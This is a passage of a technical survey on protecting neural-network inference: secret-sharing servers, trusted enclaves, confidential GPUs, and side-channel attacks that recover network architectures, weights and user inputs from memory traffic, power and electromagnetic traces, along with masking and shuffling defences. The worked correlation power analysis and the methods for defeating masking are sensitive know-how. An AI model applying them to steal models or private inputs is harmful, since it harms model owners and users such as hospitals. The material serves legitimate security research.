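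The argument is weaker against someone with power over two of the companies. A government could order both to hand over their shares, and a supplier that maintains both sets of servers could copy them. Placing the servers in different countries would reduce these risks but slow the computation. In Falcon's tests, moving the servers to different regions, with a round trip of 70 milliseconds, raised the time for the MNIST network from 0.042 seconds to 3.0 seconds. PIGEON's servers had a round trip of 0.3 milliseconds, which independent companies on different continents could not match.

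More servers would also make collusion harder. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of secret sharing that works with any number of servers and can pack several values into one set of shares. Packing reduces communication but lowers the number of colluders the system can withstand. With 11 servers, the secrets are safe from any five colluding servers if each set of shares holds one value, but only from any three if it holds three. On networks as deep as VGG-16, the method used up to 6.8 times less communication than the best earlier protocol of this kind and ran up to 1.8 times faster.

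### How an enclave works

Enclaves replace trust in separate companies with trust in a chip maker. They rely on three mechanisms.

The first is isolation, which means the processor blocks other programs, including the operating system, from reading the enclave's memory. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX isolate an entire virtual machine.

The second is memory encryption. Data is unencrypted inside the processor, but the processor encrypts it before writing it to the memory chips, so someone who removes those chips can't simply read them.

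The third, remote attestation, lets a client check the chip and the code running in the enclave. The processor computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the code and signs it with a key that only genuine chips should have. The client verifies the signature and compares the hash with the expected program's hash. It then sends its image, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.

A CNN inside an enclave can use ordinary ReLUs and arithmetic. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* cites a system, PRIVADO, whose overhead was below 20 percent. But the paper also lists ways an enclave can leak data: bugs in the program, memory accesses that depend on the data, power use, taps on the wires to the memory, and a backdoor built in by the manufacturer. Careful programming can prevent leaks through memory accesses, but it can't fix flaws in the hardware.

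### Slalom and Freivalds' test

Early SGX enclaves ran on CPUs and had only about 90 megabytes of usable protected memory, while the weights of VGG-16 take up over 500. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh designed Slalom (2018) to let an enclave use a fast GPU that it doesn't trust. The enclave sends the linear layers to the GPU and computes everything else itself.

Slalom's enclave hides the input by adding a random mask before sending it to the GPU, then subtracts the product of the mask and the weights from the GPU's result. DELPHI masks its inputs in much the same way, but it needs homomorphic encryption to prepare that product. Slalom's enclave uses ordinary arithmetic, although it must compute a new product for every image.

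The GPU might also return wrong results. Repeating the multiplication in the enclave to check them would lose the time saved by using the GPU, so Slalom uses a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds invented in the 1970s. To test whether AB = C, the enclave picks a random vector r and checks whether A(Br) = Cr.

For example, suppose the enclave wants the product of

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

where a semicolon starts a new row. The GPU returns C = [19 22; 43 50], and the enclave picks r = (1, 3). It computes Br = (23, 31), then A(Br) = (85, 193). It also computes Cr = (19 + 66, 43 + 150) = (85, 193). The two match, so it accepts the result.

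If the GPU had returned 51 instead of 50, the last entry of Cr would have been 196, and the enclave would have rejected the result. An incorrect second row of (46, 49) would pass, because 46 + 147 is also 193. But the GPU would have to guess r to choose such an error on purpose, and with r = (1, 2) the same row gives 144 instead of the correct 143. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and the entries of r can take any value, a wrong result passes with probability at most 1/p.

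The test takes 12 multiplications for 2×2 matrices, more than the eight needed to compute the product. It takes three million for 1,000×1,000 matrices, while computing the product takes a billion.

Tramèr and Boneh reported that Slalom, with both masking and checking, processed 4 to 11 times as many images as an enclave working alone. However, the GPU needs the unencrypted weights, so Slalom doesn't hide the network from the machine's operator. This is acceptable if the operator owns the network, but not if it is only renting out the hardware.

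*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a two-server system by placing a small trusted module beside each server's GPU. Attestation proves which code the module runs but not that the GPU multiplied correctly, so the modules attach authentication codes to the shares and check them before releasing a result. In the paper's performance model, this makes inference 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than trusting the GPU. The modules also see the inputs, so, as the paper acknowledges, splitting the comparisons cryptographically adds no formal secrecy over computing them directly inside the module.

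### Confidential GPUs

Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs can be part of the protected area, so the enclave no longer needs masks or Freivalds' test. The GPU's driver runs in a protected virtual machine on the CPU. The GPU provides its own attestation, blocks all other access to its memory, and exchanges only encrypted data with the virtual machine, so the weights stay hidden too.

Most of the overhead comes from encrypting this exchange. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured an overhead below 7 percent for most typical language-model queries on an H100, and close to zero for large models and long texts, where the GPU computes for longer on the same amount of data. A CNN classifies one photograph within milliseconds, so transfer delays could take up a larger share of its running time. Even an overhead several times as large would be far smaller than PIGEON's factor of 39.

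The April 2026 review *Confidential Computing Techniques in Neural Network Training and Inference* compares hardware from Intel, AMD and Nvidia with cryptographic methods and concludes that no approach yet fully balances efficiency, security and generality.

### Attacks with a probe on the memory bus

In 2025, three sets of experiments, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat its enclaves by inserting a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The simplest board cost about $50, and the other set-ups cost less than $1,000.

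WireTap and TEE.fail exploited deterministic memory encryption, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats. The attacks recovered the secret keys used for attestation by watching the memory during signing operations.

With such a key, a dishonest provider could run the client's program without any protection and still send a valid-looking attestation. The client would then send its image. TEE.fail worked on newer servers with DDR5 memory, including those using Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. It also affected confidential GPUs, because they depend on the virtual machine that runs the driver.

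Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside their products' threat models, and Xue and colleagues also exclude them. Excluding them is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers or other users of the same cloud. It is less reassuring for a hospital that wants to hide its scans from the company running the server, because that company has physical access to the machine.

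Nawaz and colleagues had proposed Otak, a system that depends less on any one chip. It splits the data between two cloud providers and uses enclaves only for preparation, before the client's data arrives. Each provider has enclaves from three manufacturers. These enclaves jointly generate the secret keys for the comparisons, so breaking one manufacturer's enclaves doesn't reveal the keys. The code inside the enclaves is under 1,300 lines, which makes it easier to check for bugs. Otak's costs for computing and traffic were 5.4 to 385 times lower than those of earlier two-server systems. But the design assumes that only one manufacturer's enclaves fail at a time, and TEE.fail broke Intel's and AMD's with the same method.

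## Recovering networks from power, electromagnetic and memory traces, 2018–2026

Attacks such as TEE.fail have to defeat an enclave first, but many cameras and drones run their networks without an enclave or encryption. In 2018, Batina and colleagues knew of no public neural-network software protected against side channels.

The attacker may want the architecture, the weights or another user's input. The architecture is usually the easiest to recover, because it determines how long each layer runs and how much memory it uses. A single weight affects only a few bits at one moment, so finding it takes many recordings, called traces. An input, such as a patient's scan, is hard to recover because the device may process it only once.

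### Layer sizes from memory traffic

Most networks don't fit inside the chip that runs them, so the chip keeps weights and intermediate values in separate memory. Encrypting this memory hides the numbers but not the addresses or the amount of data, so observers can count the values the chip reads and writes. They can also tell where a layer ends, because the next layer starts by reading what the previous one just wrote.

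Suppose a layer has C input channels of W×W values and D output channels of V×V values. Its kernels are k×k, its stride is s, and it adds a border of zeros p values wide. Then

input values read = W²C,

weights read = k²CD,

output values written = V²D,

V = ⌊(W + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1.

The example convolution from the first section has 2,304 weights and 16,384 output values. If the attacker knows from the previous layer that the input has 16 channels of 32×32 values, then k²D must be 2,304 / 16 = 144, which leaves six possible pairs of k and D.

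| Kernel width k | Output channels D | Values per output channel, 16,384 / D |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 144 | 113.8 |
| 2 | 36 | 455.1 |
| 3 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 9 | 1,820.4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 12 | 1 | 16,384 |

The values in the last column have to be square numbers, which rules out three rows. The bottom two rows would give outputs of 64×64 and 128×128, larger than the input, and ordinary convolutions don't enlarge an image. The layer must therefore have 3×3 kernels and 16 output channels of 32×32 values, with a stride of 1 and a border one value wide.

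For other layers, more than one structure fits the memory traffic. If the chip pools its results before writing them to memory, a convolution with a stride of 2 can produce the same traffic as one with a stride of 1 followed by 2×2 pooling. The second takes four times as many multiplications, so the layer's running time can help distinguish them.

According to Batina and colleagues, Hua and colleagues were the first to reconstruct convolutional networks from memory traffic and timing, using AlexNet and SqueezeNet. If several candidates remained, the attackers could train each one briefly and discard those that learned poorly. For SqueezeNet, three passes through the training data revealed large differences between candidates, whereas training the original network had taken about 70. An attacker may not have suitable training data for this step. The experiment also relied on a hardware Trojan,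 a circuit that the researchers had added to the chip to observe the traffic.

Hua and colleagues also obtained some information about the weights, but only from chips that save memory by not storing zeros. On such a chip, the amount of data written shows how many ReLU outputs are above zero. Suppose every pixel except one is zero, so that an output is ReLU(wx + b), where x is the value of the remaining pixel. If the output first rises above zero as x passes 2, then 2w + b = 0, so the bias is −2 times the weight. This gives the ratio of the bias to the weight but not the size of either.

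*Cache Telepathy* (2018) describes an attack that requires no physical access, only a program running on the same processor as the network, as can happen in a cloud data centre. Software on ordinary processors usually turns a convolution into a multiplication of two matrices. In the example, the first matrix has 1,024 rows, one for each position in the image, and 144 columns, one for each value a kernel covers. The second has 144 rows and 16 columns.

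The software cuts these matrices into blocks that fit into the processor's cache, so the number of blocks depends on the size of the layer. The attacker's program times its own memory accesses to detect when the network's software has just used a particular part of the cache, and so counts the blocks. For VGG with the OpenBLAS library, this reduced the number of possible architectures from more than 10^35 to 16. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, point out that the attack can't identify strides or the type of pooling.

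An attacker can also recover a network's architecture from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. The GPU runs one layer after another, so the field changes from layer to layer. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia et al., 2021) measured these changes with a $3 sensor and used them to reconstruct the architectures of a wide range of networks, including randomly designed ones. An attacker can train a substitute with the stolen architecture and use it to find images that the original network will misclassify.

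### Finding a weight by correlation

Correlation power analysis (CPA), a method for stealing encryption keys, can also recover a network's weights. The attacker runs the device on many known inputs and records a power trace for each. For every possible value of one weight, the attacker multiplies that value by the known inputs and predicts how much power the device would use to handle the products. The correct value should give the predictions that best match the traces.

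The simplest way to predict power use is to count the ones in the binary product. Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the inputs are 5, 10 and 12. The products are 15, 30 and 36, or 1111, 11110 and 100100 in binary, with 4, 4 and 2 ones. The device should therefore use less power for the third input than for the other two.

The attacker measures the agreement with Pearson's correlation coefficient,

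ρ = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²),

where hᵢ is the predicted number of ones for input i, tᵢ is the measured power, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. The result is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If the power measurements are 41, 39 and 30, in arbitrary units, three of the guesses compare as follows.

| Guessed weight | Ones for input 5 | Ones for input 10 | Ones for input 12 | Correlation |
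|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −0.99 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.99 |

A weight of 5 doesn't fit, because it predicts the most power for the input that used the least. Three inputs are far too few in practice. For example, a weight of 11 would also give a correlation of 0.99, and the attacker would need more inputs to rule it out.

More inputs don't help distinguish 3 from 6, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. The attacker has to look at the next step, when the device adds a second product. Suppose the second weight is 1 and the second input is always 1. With a first weight of 3, the sums are 16, 31 and 37, which have 1, 5 and 3 ones. With a first weight of 6, the sums are 31, 61 and 73, which have 5, 5 and 3.

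The pair 6 and 2 would still match the pair 3 and 1, because it doubles every sum. But an 8-bit weight can't exceed 127. Designers usually scale the weights to use most of this range, so at least one weight in the layer is probably too large to double.

CPA is practical because the attacker can find the weights one at a time. Each output in the example convolution depends on 144 weights, and each 8-bit weight has 256 possible values. Testing every combination would take about 10^347 guesses, while testing each weight separately takes 144 × 256 = 36,864.

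### A complete network from a microcontroller

Batina and colleagues used this method on two inexpensive microcontrollers, an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. They opened the package of the 8-bit chip and recorded its electromagnetic emissions with a small probe. These chips do one multiplication at a time, so the individual neurons of a small network were visible in a trace.

On the 8-bit chip, the activation function ReLU took 6 microseconds on average, tanh 185, sigmoid 189 and softmax 814. The averages for tanh and sigmoid are close, but tanh took only 52 microseconds for some inputs, while sigmoid never took less than 152.

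The boundaries between layers were harder to see. To find them, the group tried to recover each neuron's weights under two assumptions. Either the neuron was in the current layer and received the same inputs as the previous neurons, or it was in the next layer and received their outputs. The correct assumption gave the higher correlation.

The weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. 3 is stored as 1.5 × 2 and 6 as 1.5 × 4, so they have the same fraction but different exponents. Batina and colleagues recovered the parts separately, which let them tell 3 from 6. They assumed that every weight was between −5 and 5 and searched in steps of 0.01. They used 1,000 traces per experiment on the 8-bit chip, and the ARM chip required about twice as many.

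One weight of 0.89 was recovered as 0.890625. Errors of this size in the weights hardly change a network, so stealing a network is easier in this respect than stealing an encryption key, which is useless if even one bit is wrong.

In the 2019 version of the study, the team recovered larger networks from the ARM chip. One had four hidden layers of 200 neurons each and classified MNIST digits. The copy had an average error of 0.0025 per weight and reached 98.15 percent accuracy, compared with 98.16 percent for the original. The team also used about 50,000 traces to attack a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with three convolutional layers, three pooling layers and a fully connected layer. That copy reached 78.11 percent, compared with 78.47 percent for the original.

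Kurian and colleagues note that the attack didn't identify kernel sizes, strides or padding and didn't extract biases, so the attacker would need another source for these. They also list weight extraction from the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracies that Batina's team reported.

### Recovering the user's image

CPA can also find an unknown input if the attacker knows the weights, for instance because the network is public. The attacker can't average over many runs because each user's input is different, but within a single run, the first layer multiplies the same input value by many weights. Batina and colleagues cut one trace into short pieces, one per multiplication, and analysed them as separate traces.

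They needed at least 20 multiplications to recover a value reliably, and found that the attack worked well if the first hidden layer had at least 40 neurons. They tested it only on fully connected layers, but a convolution would also involve plenty of multiplications. In the example layer, each input value away from the border is multiplied by nine weights for each of the 16 output channels, or 144 in total.

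In *I Know What You See*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) recovered images from the power use of an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. They targeted a convolution circuit with a line buffer, which holds the most recent rows of the image while the kernel slides across them. Each time the kernel moves, new pixel values replace the old ones in the circuit, and power use rises with the number of bits that change. Few bits change across a plain background, where neighbouring pixels are almost equal, but many more change along the outline of an object, so the power trace contains a rough picture of the image.

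*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) reports that the attack didn't require the network's weights. The attack depended on the line buffer, which Batina and colleagues consider a very particular design choice. Mohammadi and colleagues also list a later attack that stole inputs remotely from cloud FPGAs, so physical access isn't always necessary.

### Weights from Nvidia's small GPUs

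GPUs are much harder to attack than microcontrollers because they run many threads at once, in an order that can change between runs, and their clock speed fluctuates. Until 2023, attacks on GPUs had recovered only network architectures. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first to extract weights. Its targets were Nvidia's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, which manufacturers build into devices such as cameras and robots.

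The attack works because even a GPU can't compute a convolution in one step. It builds up each output as a series of partial sums,

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ.

An attacker who knows the previous sum sⱼ₋₁ and the input xⱼ can guess the weight wⱼ and calculate the new sum. Horvath and colleagues successfully used two methods to predict the signal, one based on the number of ones in the new sum and the other on the number of bits that change when it replaces the old sum.

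Horvath's team had full physical access to the device and assumed that the attacker knows the network's architecture. They also set the weights on an identical second device to find out when each weight affects the signal. Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, call this a profiled attack. Separate attacks that recover network architectures from GPUs could supply the architecture, but Horvath's team didn't test the two together.

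The target used the real EfficientNet-B0 architecture but had random weights. On the Jetson Nano, the weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers. There are 35,330 of these between −5 and 5, so testing all of them for each weight was feasible. The team recovered parameters from the first two convolutions.

On the Orin Nano, the weights were 8-bit integers, which should make guessing easier, but the GPU multiplies four pairs of these numbers in a single instruction and adds the products. In most layers, the attacker therefore has to guess four weights together, which gives 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. The first convolution avoided this problem because its input had only one channel. For a separate fully connected layer, the team chose inputs in which three of the four values were zero, so that only one weight affected the sum. They left open whether an attacker could force such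 zeros deep inside a network.

Nobody has extracted a complete network in this way. At six minutes per weight, the roughly 5.3 million parameters of EfficientNet-B0 would take about 60 years on one analysis machine. The work is easy to divide, so a thousand machines might need about three weeks if the attack works equally well in all the later layers. Horvath and colleagues thought a government or a large company could manage this, though they could not do it themselves. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised customers to prevent physical access.

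### Architectures from Google's Edge TPU

Kurian and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU, a Google chip designed to run neural networks in small devices. Google doesn't publish the chip's internal design, but the team inferred from its electromagnetic emissions that it runs at 500 megahertz. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which is about protecting the same chip, also reports the chip's main activity around this frequency.

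Earlier attacks often trained a classifier to recognise layers from their traces. Such a classifier can fail on a network unlike those in its training data, and the number of possible networks is very large. For a single layer, Kurian and colleagues counted 5,528 plausible combinations of settings such as kernel size, stride, number of filters and activation function. A layer's signal also depends on its input size, and therefore on all the layers before it. Two layers allow about 30 million combinations.

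The team avoided this by identifying one layer at a time, starting with the first. They ran every possible first layer on the chip, recorded a trace of each and chose the one whose trace correlated best with the target's. They then fixed this layer and tried every possible second layer, and so on. The number of tests thus grows in proportion to the number of layers.

The attack correctly identified an average of 99.91 percent of the layers' settings across 18 networks, including ResNet-50. It made no mistakes on 14 of them. The errors on the others were small, such as 963 outputs instead of 965 in a fully connected layer of MobileNetV2.

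The 99.91 percent doesn't cover everything an attacker would need to know. In a ResNet, some layers add the output of an earlier layer, and the trace doesn't show which one. The team could find out by setting the weights of individual layers to zero, but they didn't show how an attacker would do this on someone else's device. Their accuracy figures assume that the attacker guesses these connections correctly. The attacker must also be able to run other networks on the chip, which is easy on the development board they used but may be impossible on a locked commercial product.

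The following table compares the work that the attacks on the three chips required.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano | Edge TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 9,564 parameters in two layers | 316 weights in one layer | Layer settings, no weights |
| Assumed known | Architecture | Architecture | Software format, connections between layers |
| Traces | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million | One per possible setting |
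| Recording and aligning traces | 11 to 12 days | 2 days | 2.75 hours per layer |
| Analysis | 6 minutes per weight | 5 minutes per weight | 15 minutes per layer |

At three hours per layer, the 28 layers of MobileNetV1 would take three and a half days, and the 242 layers of the largest network in the test a month. On the Jetson Nano, an attacker needs to record the traces only once, because the same traces can be used for every weight, but analysing the 9,564 parameters one by one would take about 40 days.

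Results on other accelerators vary. Mohammadi and colleagues list an attack called NNLeak that extracted complete networks from a chip's power use. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, published by Brosch, Probst and colleagues in January 2026, describes a much more limited result by Gongye and colleagues on a highly parallel accelerator. Their attack recovered weights from the first two layers, but only for kernels with one input channel and one output channel. Brosch and colleagues conclude that measuring the whole chip's power use isn't enough on such hardware, and that an attacker would need to place a probe close to the individual multipliers.

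## Testing for leakage and hiding it: masking and shuffling, 2019–2026

Correlation power analysis works because a chip combines a known input with a secret weight at a predictable moment. Masking replaces the input with random shares, and shuffling makes the moment unpredictable. Researchers have built both into neural-network hardware and software since 2019. Neither makes an attack impossible, so the main measure of their protection is how many traces an attacker needs.

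### Looking for leaks without attacking

The usual test, test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), compares two groups of power traces, one recorded while the device processes the same input repeatedly and the other while it processes random inputs. If the average power at some moment differs between the groups, the device's power use at that moment depends on the data. The test doesn't involve recovering any weights.

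For every point in the trace, the tester calculates Welch's t,

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two averages, s₁² and s₂² the variances, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of traces. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak.

Suppose the averages differ by 0.02 and both variances are 1. With n traces in each group, t is 0.02 / √(2/n), which reaches 4.5 when

n = 2 × (4.5 / 0.02)² = 101,250.

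With 50,000 traces per group, t would be only about 3.2, and the device would pass despite the leak. If the difference were 0.01, the tester would need 405,000 traces per group. A pass therefore shows only that any leak is too small to detect with the number of traces used.

The time it takes to record and analyse traces limits how many a test can use. When Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) tested the protected network in *BoMaNet*, each trace had about 15 million points. Two million traces took a week to record and filled 28 terabytes, and the analysis took another three days. At that rate, recording 100 million traces, as some tests of encryption hardware do, would have taken about a year.

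Long traces also produce false alarms. Even if a device leaks nothing, t passes the threshold by chance at about seven points in a million. A trace of 15 million points would have around 100 such crossings if the points were independent, though neighbouring points in a real trace aren't. A single crossing in a trace this long is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

A device can pass the test and still be vulnerable, because the test compares averages and misses leaks that change only the variance. The result also holds only for the conditions in the laboratory. A failure also does not prove that an attacker can recover weights, because the device may be leaking only its input, which the attacker already knows.

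Counting the traces that a real attack needs is more direct than a t-test, but the count depends on the attack. In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) needed around 40,000 traces to recover weights from their unprotected design in one experiment, while 200 were enough in another that used the protected design with its masks switched off. An attack can also fail because the attacker chose the wrong operation or a poor model of the chip's power use, and the t-test requires neither choice.

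### Masking and the sign problem

Masking is secret sharing inside a single chip. Linear layers are easy to mask because the chip can multiply each share by the weight separately. An attacker who knows the input but not the random number used to split it can't predict the power use of either multiplication.

ReLU depends on the sign of the recombined value, but recombining the shares would create the leak that masking is meant to prevent. Two-party protocols avoid recombining them by exchanging messages, while a masked chip uses extra logic and fresh random bits.

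MaskedNet was the first hardware design to protect a neural network in this way. It runs on an FPGA and classifies MNIST digits with three fully connected hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The weights are all +1 or −1, so the first layer only adds and subtracts pixels. The activation function keeps only the sign of the sum, which makes it simpler than ReLU.

MaskedNet leaked information because its adders don't wrap around as in modular arithmetic. Pixels range from 0 to 255, and the chip subtracts a random number in the same range from each pixel to produce a share. For a pixel of 200, the share is negative for 55 of the 256 possible random numbers, or 21 percent. For a pixel of 50, it is negative for 205 of them, or 80 percent. The sign of the share therefore reveals something about the pixel.

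Dubey and colleagues computed this sign with gates that produce every bit together with its opposite, which keeps their power use nearly constant. The remaining variation still allowed a statistical test to detect the sign after 40,000 traces.

For the activation function, the chip finds the sign of the sum by working through the two shares bit by bit. At each of 19 steps, a small lookup table calculates the carry and combines it with a fresh random bit, so the true carry never appears outside the table. The last step gives the sign, which is also masked.

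With these protections switched on, the attack that had succeeded with 200 traces failed with 100,000. The number of clock cycles rose from 3,192 to 7,248, a factor of 2.3, although the abstract gives 2.8. The amount of logic also rose by a factor of 2.3.

### Masking every gate

BoMaNet avoids the leaking sign by masking individual bits. It splits each bit into two random bits whose XOR is the original, where XOR is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The chip can XOR two masked bits by processing each share separately, but an AND gate has to combine shares. If the inputs are a = a₀ ⊕ a₁ and b = b₀ ⊕ b₁, the chip draws a random bit r and outputs the shares

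r and r ⊕ a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁.

Their XOR is the product ab, because the two copies of r cancel out.

The order of these operations is critical. If a₀b₀ and a₀b₁ are XORed before r arrives, the wire briefly carries a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ = a₀b, which depends on the secret bit b. Signals in a real circuit arrive at slightly different times, and the brief wrong values this causes, called glitches, can undo the masking. BoMaNet therefore holds the signals in registers so that they arrive in the right order.

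The registers make addition slow. A 20-bit sum takes 100 cycles to compute and one more to store, and the next addition for the same neuron can't start until then. BoMaNet fills the time by working on 101 neurons in turn, so masking adds only 3.5 percent to the time to process a complete image. Storing the 101 unfinished sums accounts for more than 60 percent of the added logic.

The 3.5 percent is relative to a very slow design with a single adder. BoMaNet needs 2.94 million cycles per image, about 400 times as many as MaskedNet, which does up to 1,024 additions in parallel. *Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks* (Maji, 2022) puts BoMaNet's latency overhead at 101 times, in a comparison based on only 50 multiply-and-add operations.

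BoMaNet passed the t-test with two million traces, except at the start of the run. Dubey and colleagues attribute the leakage there to the chip loading the pixels, which the attacker already knows.

Maji's group built a chip that uses a threshold implementation, a stronger kind of masking that splits each bit into three shares. As in the three-server protocols, the chip divides the products in an AND into three groups, each of which uses only two of the three shares of each input. Because each group lacks one share of each input, its signals can't reveal the secret even if they arrive in the wrong order.

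The chip also stores its weights encrypted and decrypts them with a masked circuit. It supports weights other than +1 and −1, and can run fully connected networks and one-dimensional convolutions. Its multiply-and-add operation failed the t-test after about 1,200 traces when unprotected, but passed with two million once protection was on. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* reports a 5.5× energy overhead.

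| | MaskedNet | BoMaNet | Threshold chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares per value | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Area, compared with no masking | 2.3 times | 5.9 times | 1.64 times |
| Time, compared with no masking | 2.3 times | 1.035 times | 1.4 times |
| Test | Correlation attack | t-test | t-test |
| Traces withstood | 100,000 | 2 million, except at the start | 2 million |

The threshold chip's area overhead looks surprisingly low for a design with three shares, partly because the figure covers the whole chip, including memory, while the other two figures include only logic.

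### Second-order attacks

These results all cover attacks that use average power. Suppose a chip handles both shares of a bit at the same moment and uses one unit of power for each 1. If the secret bit is 0, the shares are both 0 or both 1, so the power is 0 or 2. If the secret bit is 1, one share is 0 and the other is 1, so the power is always 1. The average is 1 in both cases, but the variance is 1 when the secret is 0 and 0 when the secret is 1. A second-order attack subtracts the average from every trace, squares the result and looks for correlations as usual.

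Squaring also magnifies the measurement noise, so the benefit of masking depends on how noisy the traces are. In this example, a tester could compare traces for a secret of 0 with traces for a secret of 1 and count how many traces it takes for t to reach 4.5.

| Standard deviation of noise | Traces per group, unmasked bit | Traces per group, masked bit, squared |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 41 | 162 |
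| 10 | 4,050 | 818,100 |

Masking multiplies the number of traces by four when there is little noise and by about 200 when there is a lot.

A second-order attack on MaskedNet succeeded with about 3,700 traces. Dubey and colleagues ran it to show that their measurements were good enough to make the first-order attack's failure meaningful. But an attacker can use either method, so masking raised the number of traces needed from 200 to about 3,700, not to more than 100,000. Their laboratory board had unusually little noise, so attacking a commercial device would take more traces in both cases.

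A second-order test of the whole BoMaNet network found no leakage in a million traces. The team then tested 32 copies of the network's masked AND gate, all running slowly on the same inputs. The second-order test found clear leakage in 500,000 traces, while the first-order test found none. A longer version of the work, *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021), added shuffling to make a simple second-order attack harder.

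### Heating a masked network

Masking also assumes that the circuits for different shares don't influence each other's power use. Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Bake It Till You Make It* that this assumption can fail when the chip gets hot. Heat changes how fast signals travel through a circuit, and therefore how the power use of neighbouring circuits combines.

Mehta's team also studied ModuloNet, a later masked design from Dubey's group that avoids the sign leak by using modular arithmetic. Its code wasn't available, so they rebuilt it from the published description, with 100 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer. The first version failed the t-test. A verification tool traced the leak to the way the chip stored single-bit shares before converting them into larger numbers. The team thought the original designers might already have fixed this problem. After the team fixed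 it in their own version, the network passed the test with two million traces.

An attacker can heat the chip just by sending images whose pixels alternate between patterns of zeros and ones, because writing them to memory flips many bits in every cycle. This raised the chip's temperature from 42 to 73 °C in the experiment, which is within its normal operating range, and the network then failed the t-test. The team also tried heating the chip in an oven at 61.5 °C, which should bring it to about 70 °C. The following table gives the number of traces each attack needed.

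| Attack | Hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| First-order, masks off | 230,000 | 70,000 |
| First-order, masks on | failed with 1 million | failed with 500,000 |
| Second-order, masks on | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| First-order, masks on, heated through memory | 880,000 | 200,000 |
| First-order, masks on, heated in oven | 70,000 | 110,000 |

Heating the chip through its memory gave the attacker no advantage over an ordinary second-order attack, which needed 200,000 traces for either layer. Only heating the chip in an oven reduced that number. The counts are rough, since the masked hidden layer apparently leaked more readily when hot than the unmasked one did at normal temperature.

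The team didn't carry out the complete attack with real images. They produced the heat with memory blocks added to the design, and they measured the temperature on a different board with a similar chip. The experiment is still good evidence that a t-test at room temperature isn't enough for a device that may run hot.

### Shuffling the multiplications

A neuron's weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its multiplications, so a device can do them in a new random order each time. The attacker then doesn't know which part of the trace belongs to which weight.

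Suppose a weight causes a difference of 0.2 in average power, with a variance of 1. Welch's t reaches 4.5 after about 1,000 traces per group. If the device shuffles ten multiplications, the attacker's target appears at any given position in only a tenth of the traces, so the average difference falls to 0.02. Reaching 4.5 then takes about 101,000 traces per group, as in the first example. Shuffling N operations thus multiplies the number of traces needed by N².

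An attacker can use fewer traces by adding up the measurements at all ten positions in each trace. The sum always includes the right multiplication, so the difference is 0.2 again, but the variance is now 10. This attack takes about 10,000 traces, so shuffling N multiplications increases the number of traces needed by a factor of N instead of N². The example convolution has 144 multiplications per output, so shuffling them would multiply the number of traces by between 144 and 20,736, depending on the attack.

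Shuffling neurons as well as multiplications makes the attack even harder. Puškáč and colleagues cite an estimate that it would need about 47 million measurements for a network with layers of only 15, 10 and 10 neurons.

These estimates assume that the order stays secret. Software usually generates the order with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which goes through a list from the last position to the first and swaps each entry with a randomly chosen one at the same position or earlier. To choose among seven positions, for example, the software draws a large random number and takes the remainder after division by 7.

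Ganesan and colleagues found that the power this division uses reveals the numbers involved. An attacker can then work out every swap, put the pieces of each trace back in their original order and attack the weights as if they had never been shuffled. Their solution was to shuffle in hardware, which doesn't help on an ordinary microcontroller.

Puškáč and colleagues repaired the software instead. Before dividing, their version multiplies the random number by a secret number and adds a random multiple of 7. If the secret number is 3 and the random multiple is 28, the device divides 11 × 3 + 28 = 61 by 7 and gets a remainder of 5. It then multiplies this remainder by a second secret number, also 5, which undoes the multiplication by 3 because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The result, 25, leaves a remainder of 4, the same choice as before. The device does this last step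 using only doubling, addition and subtraction, which avoids another division.

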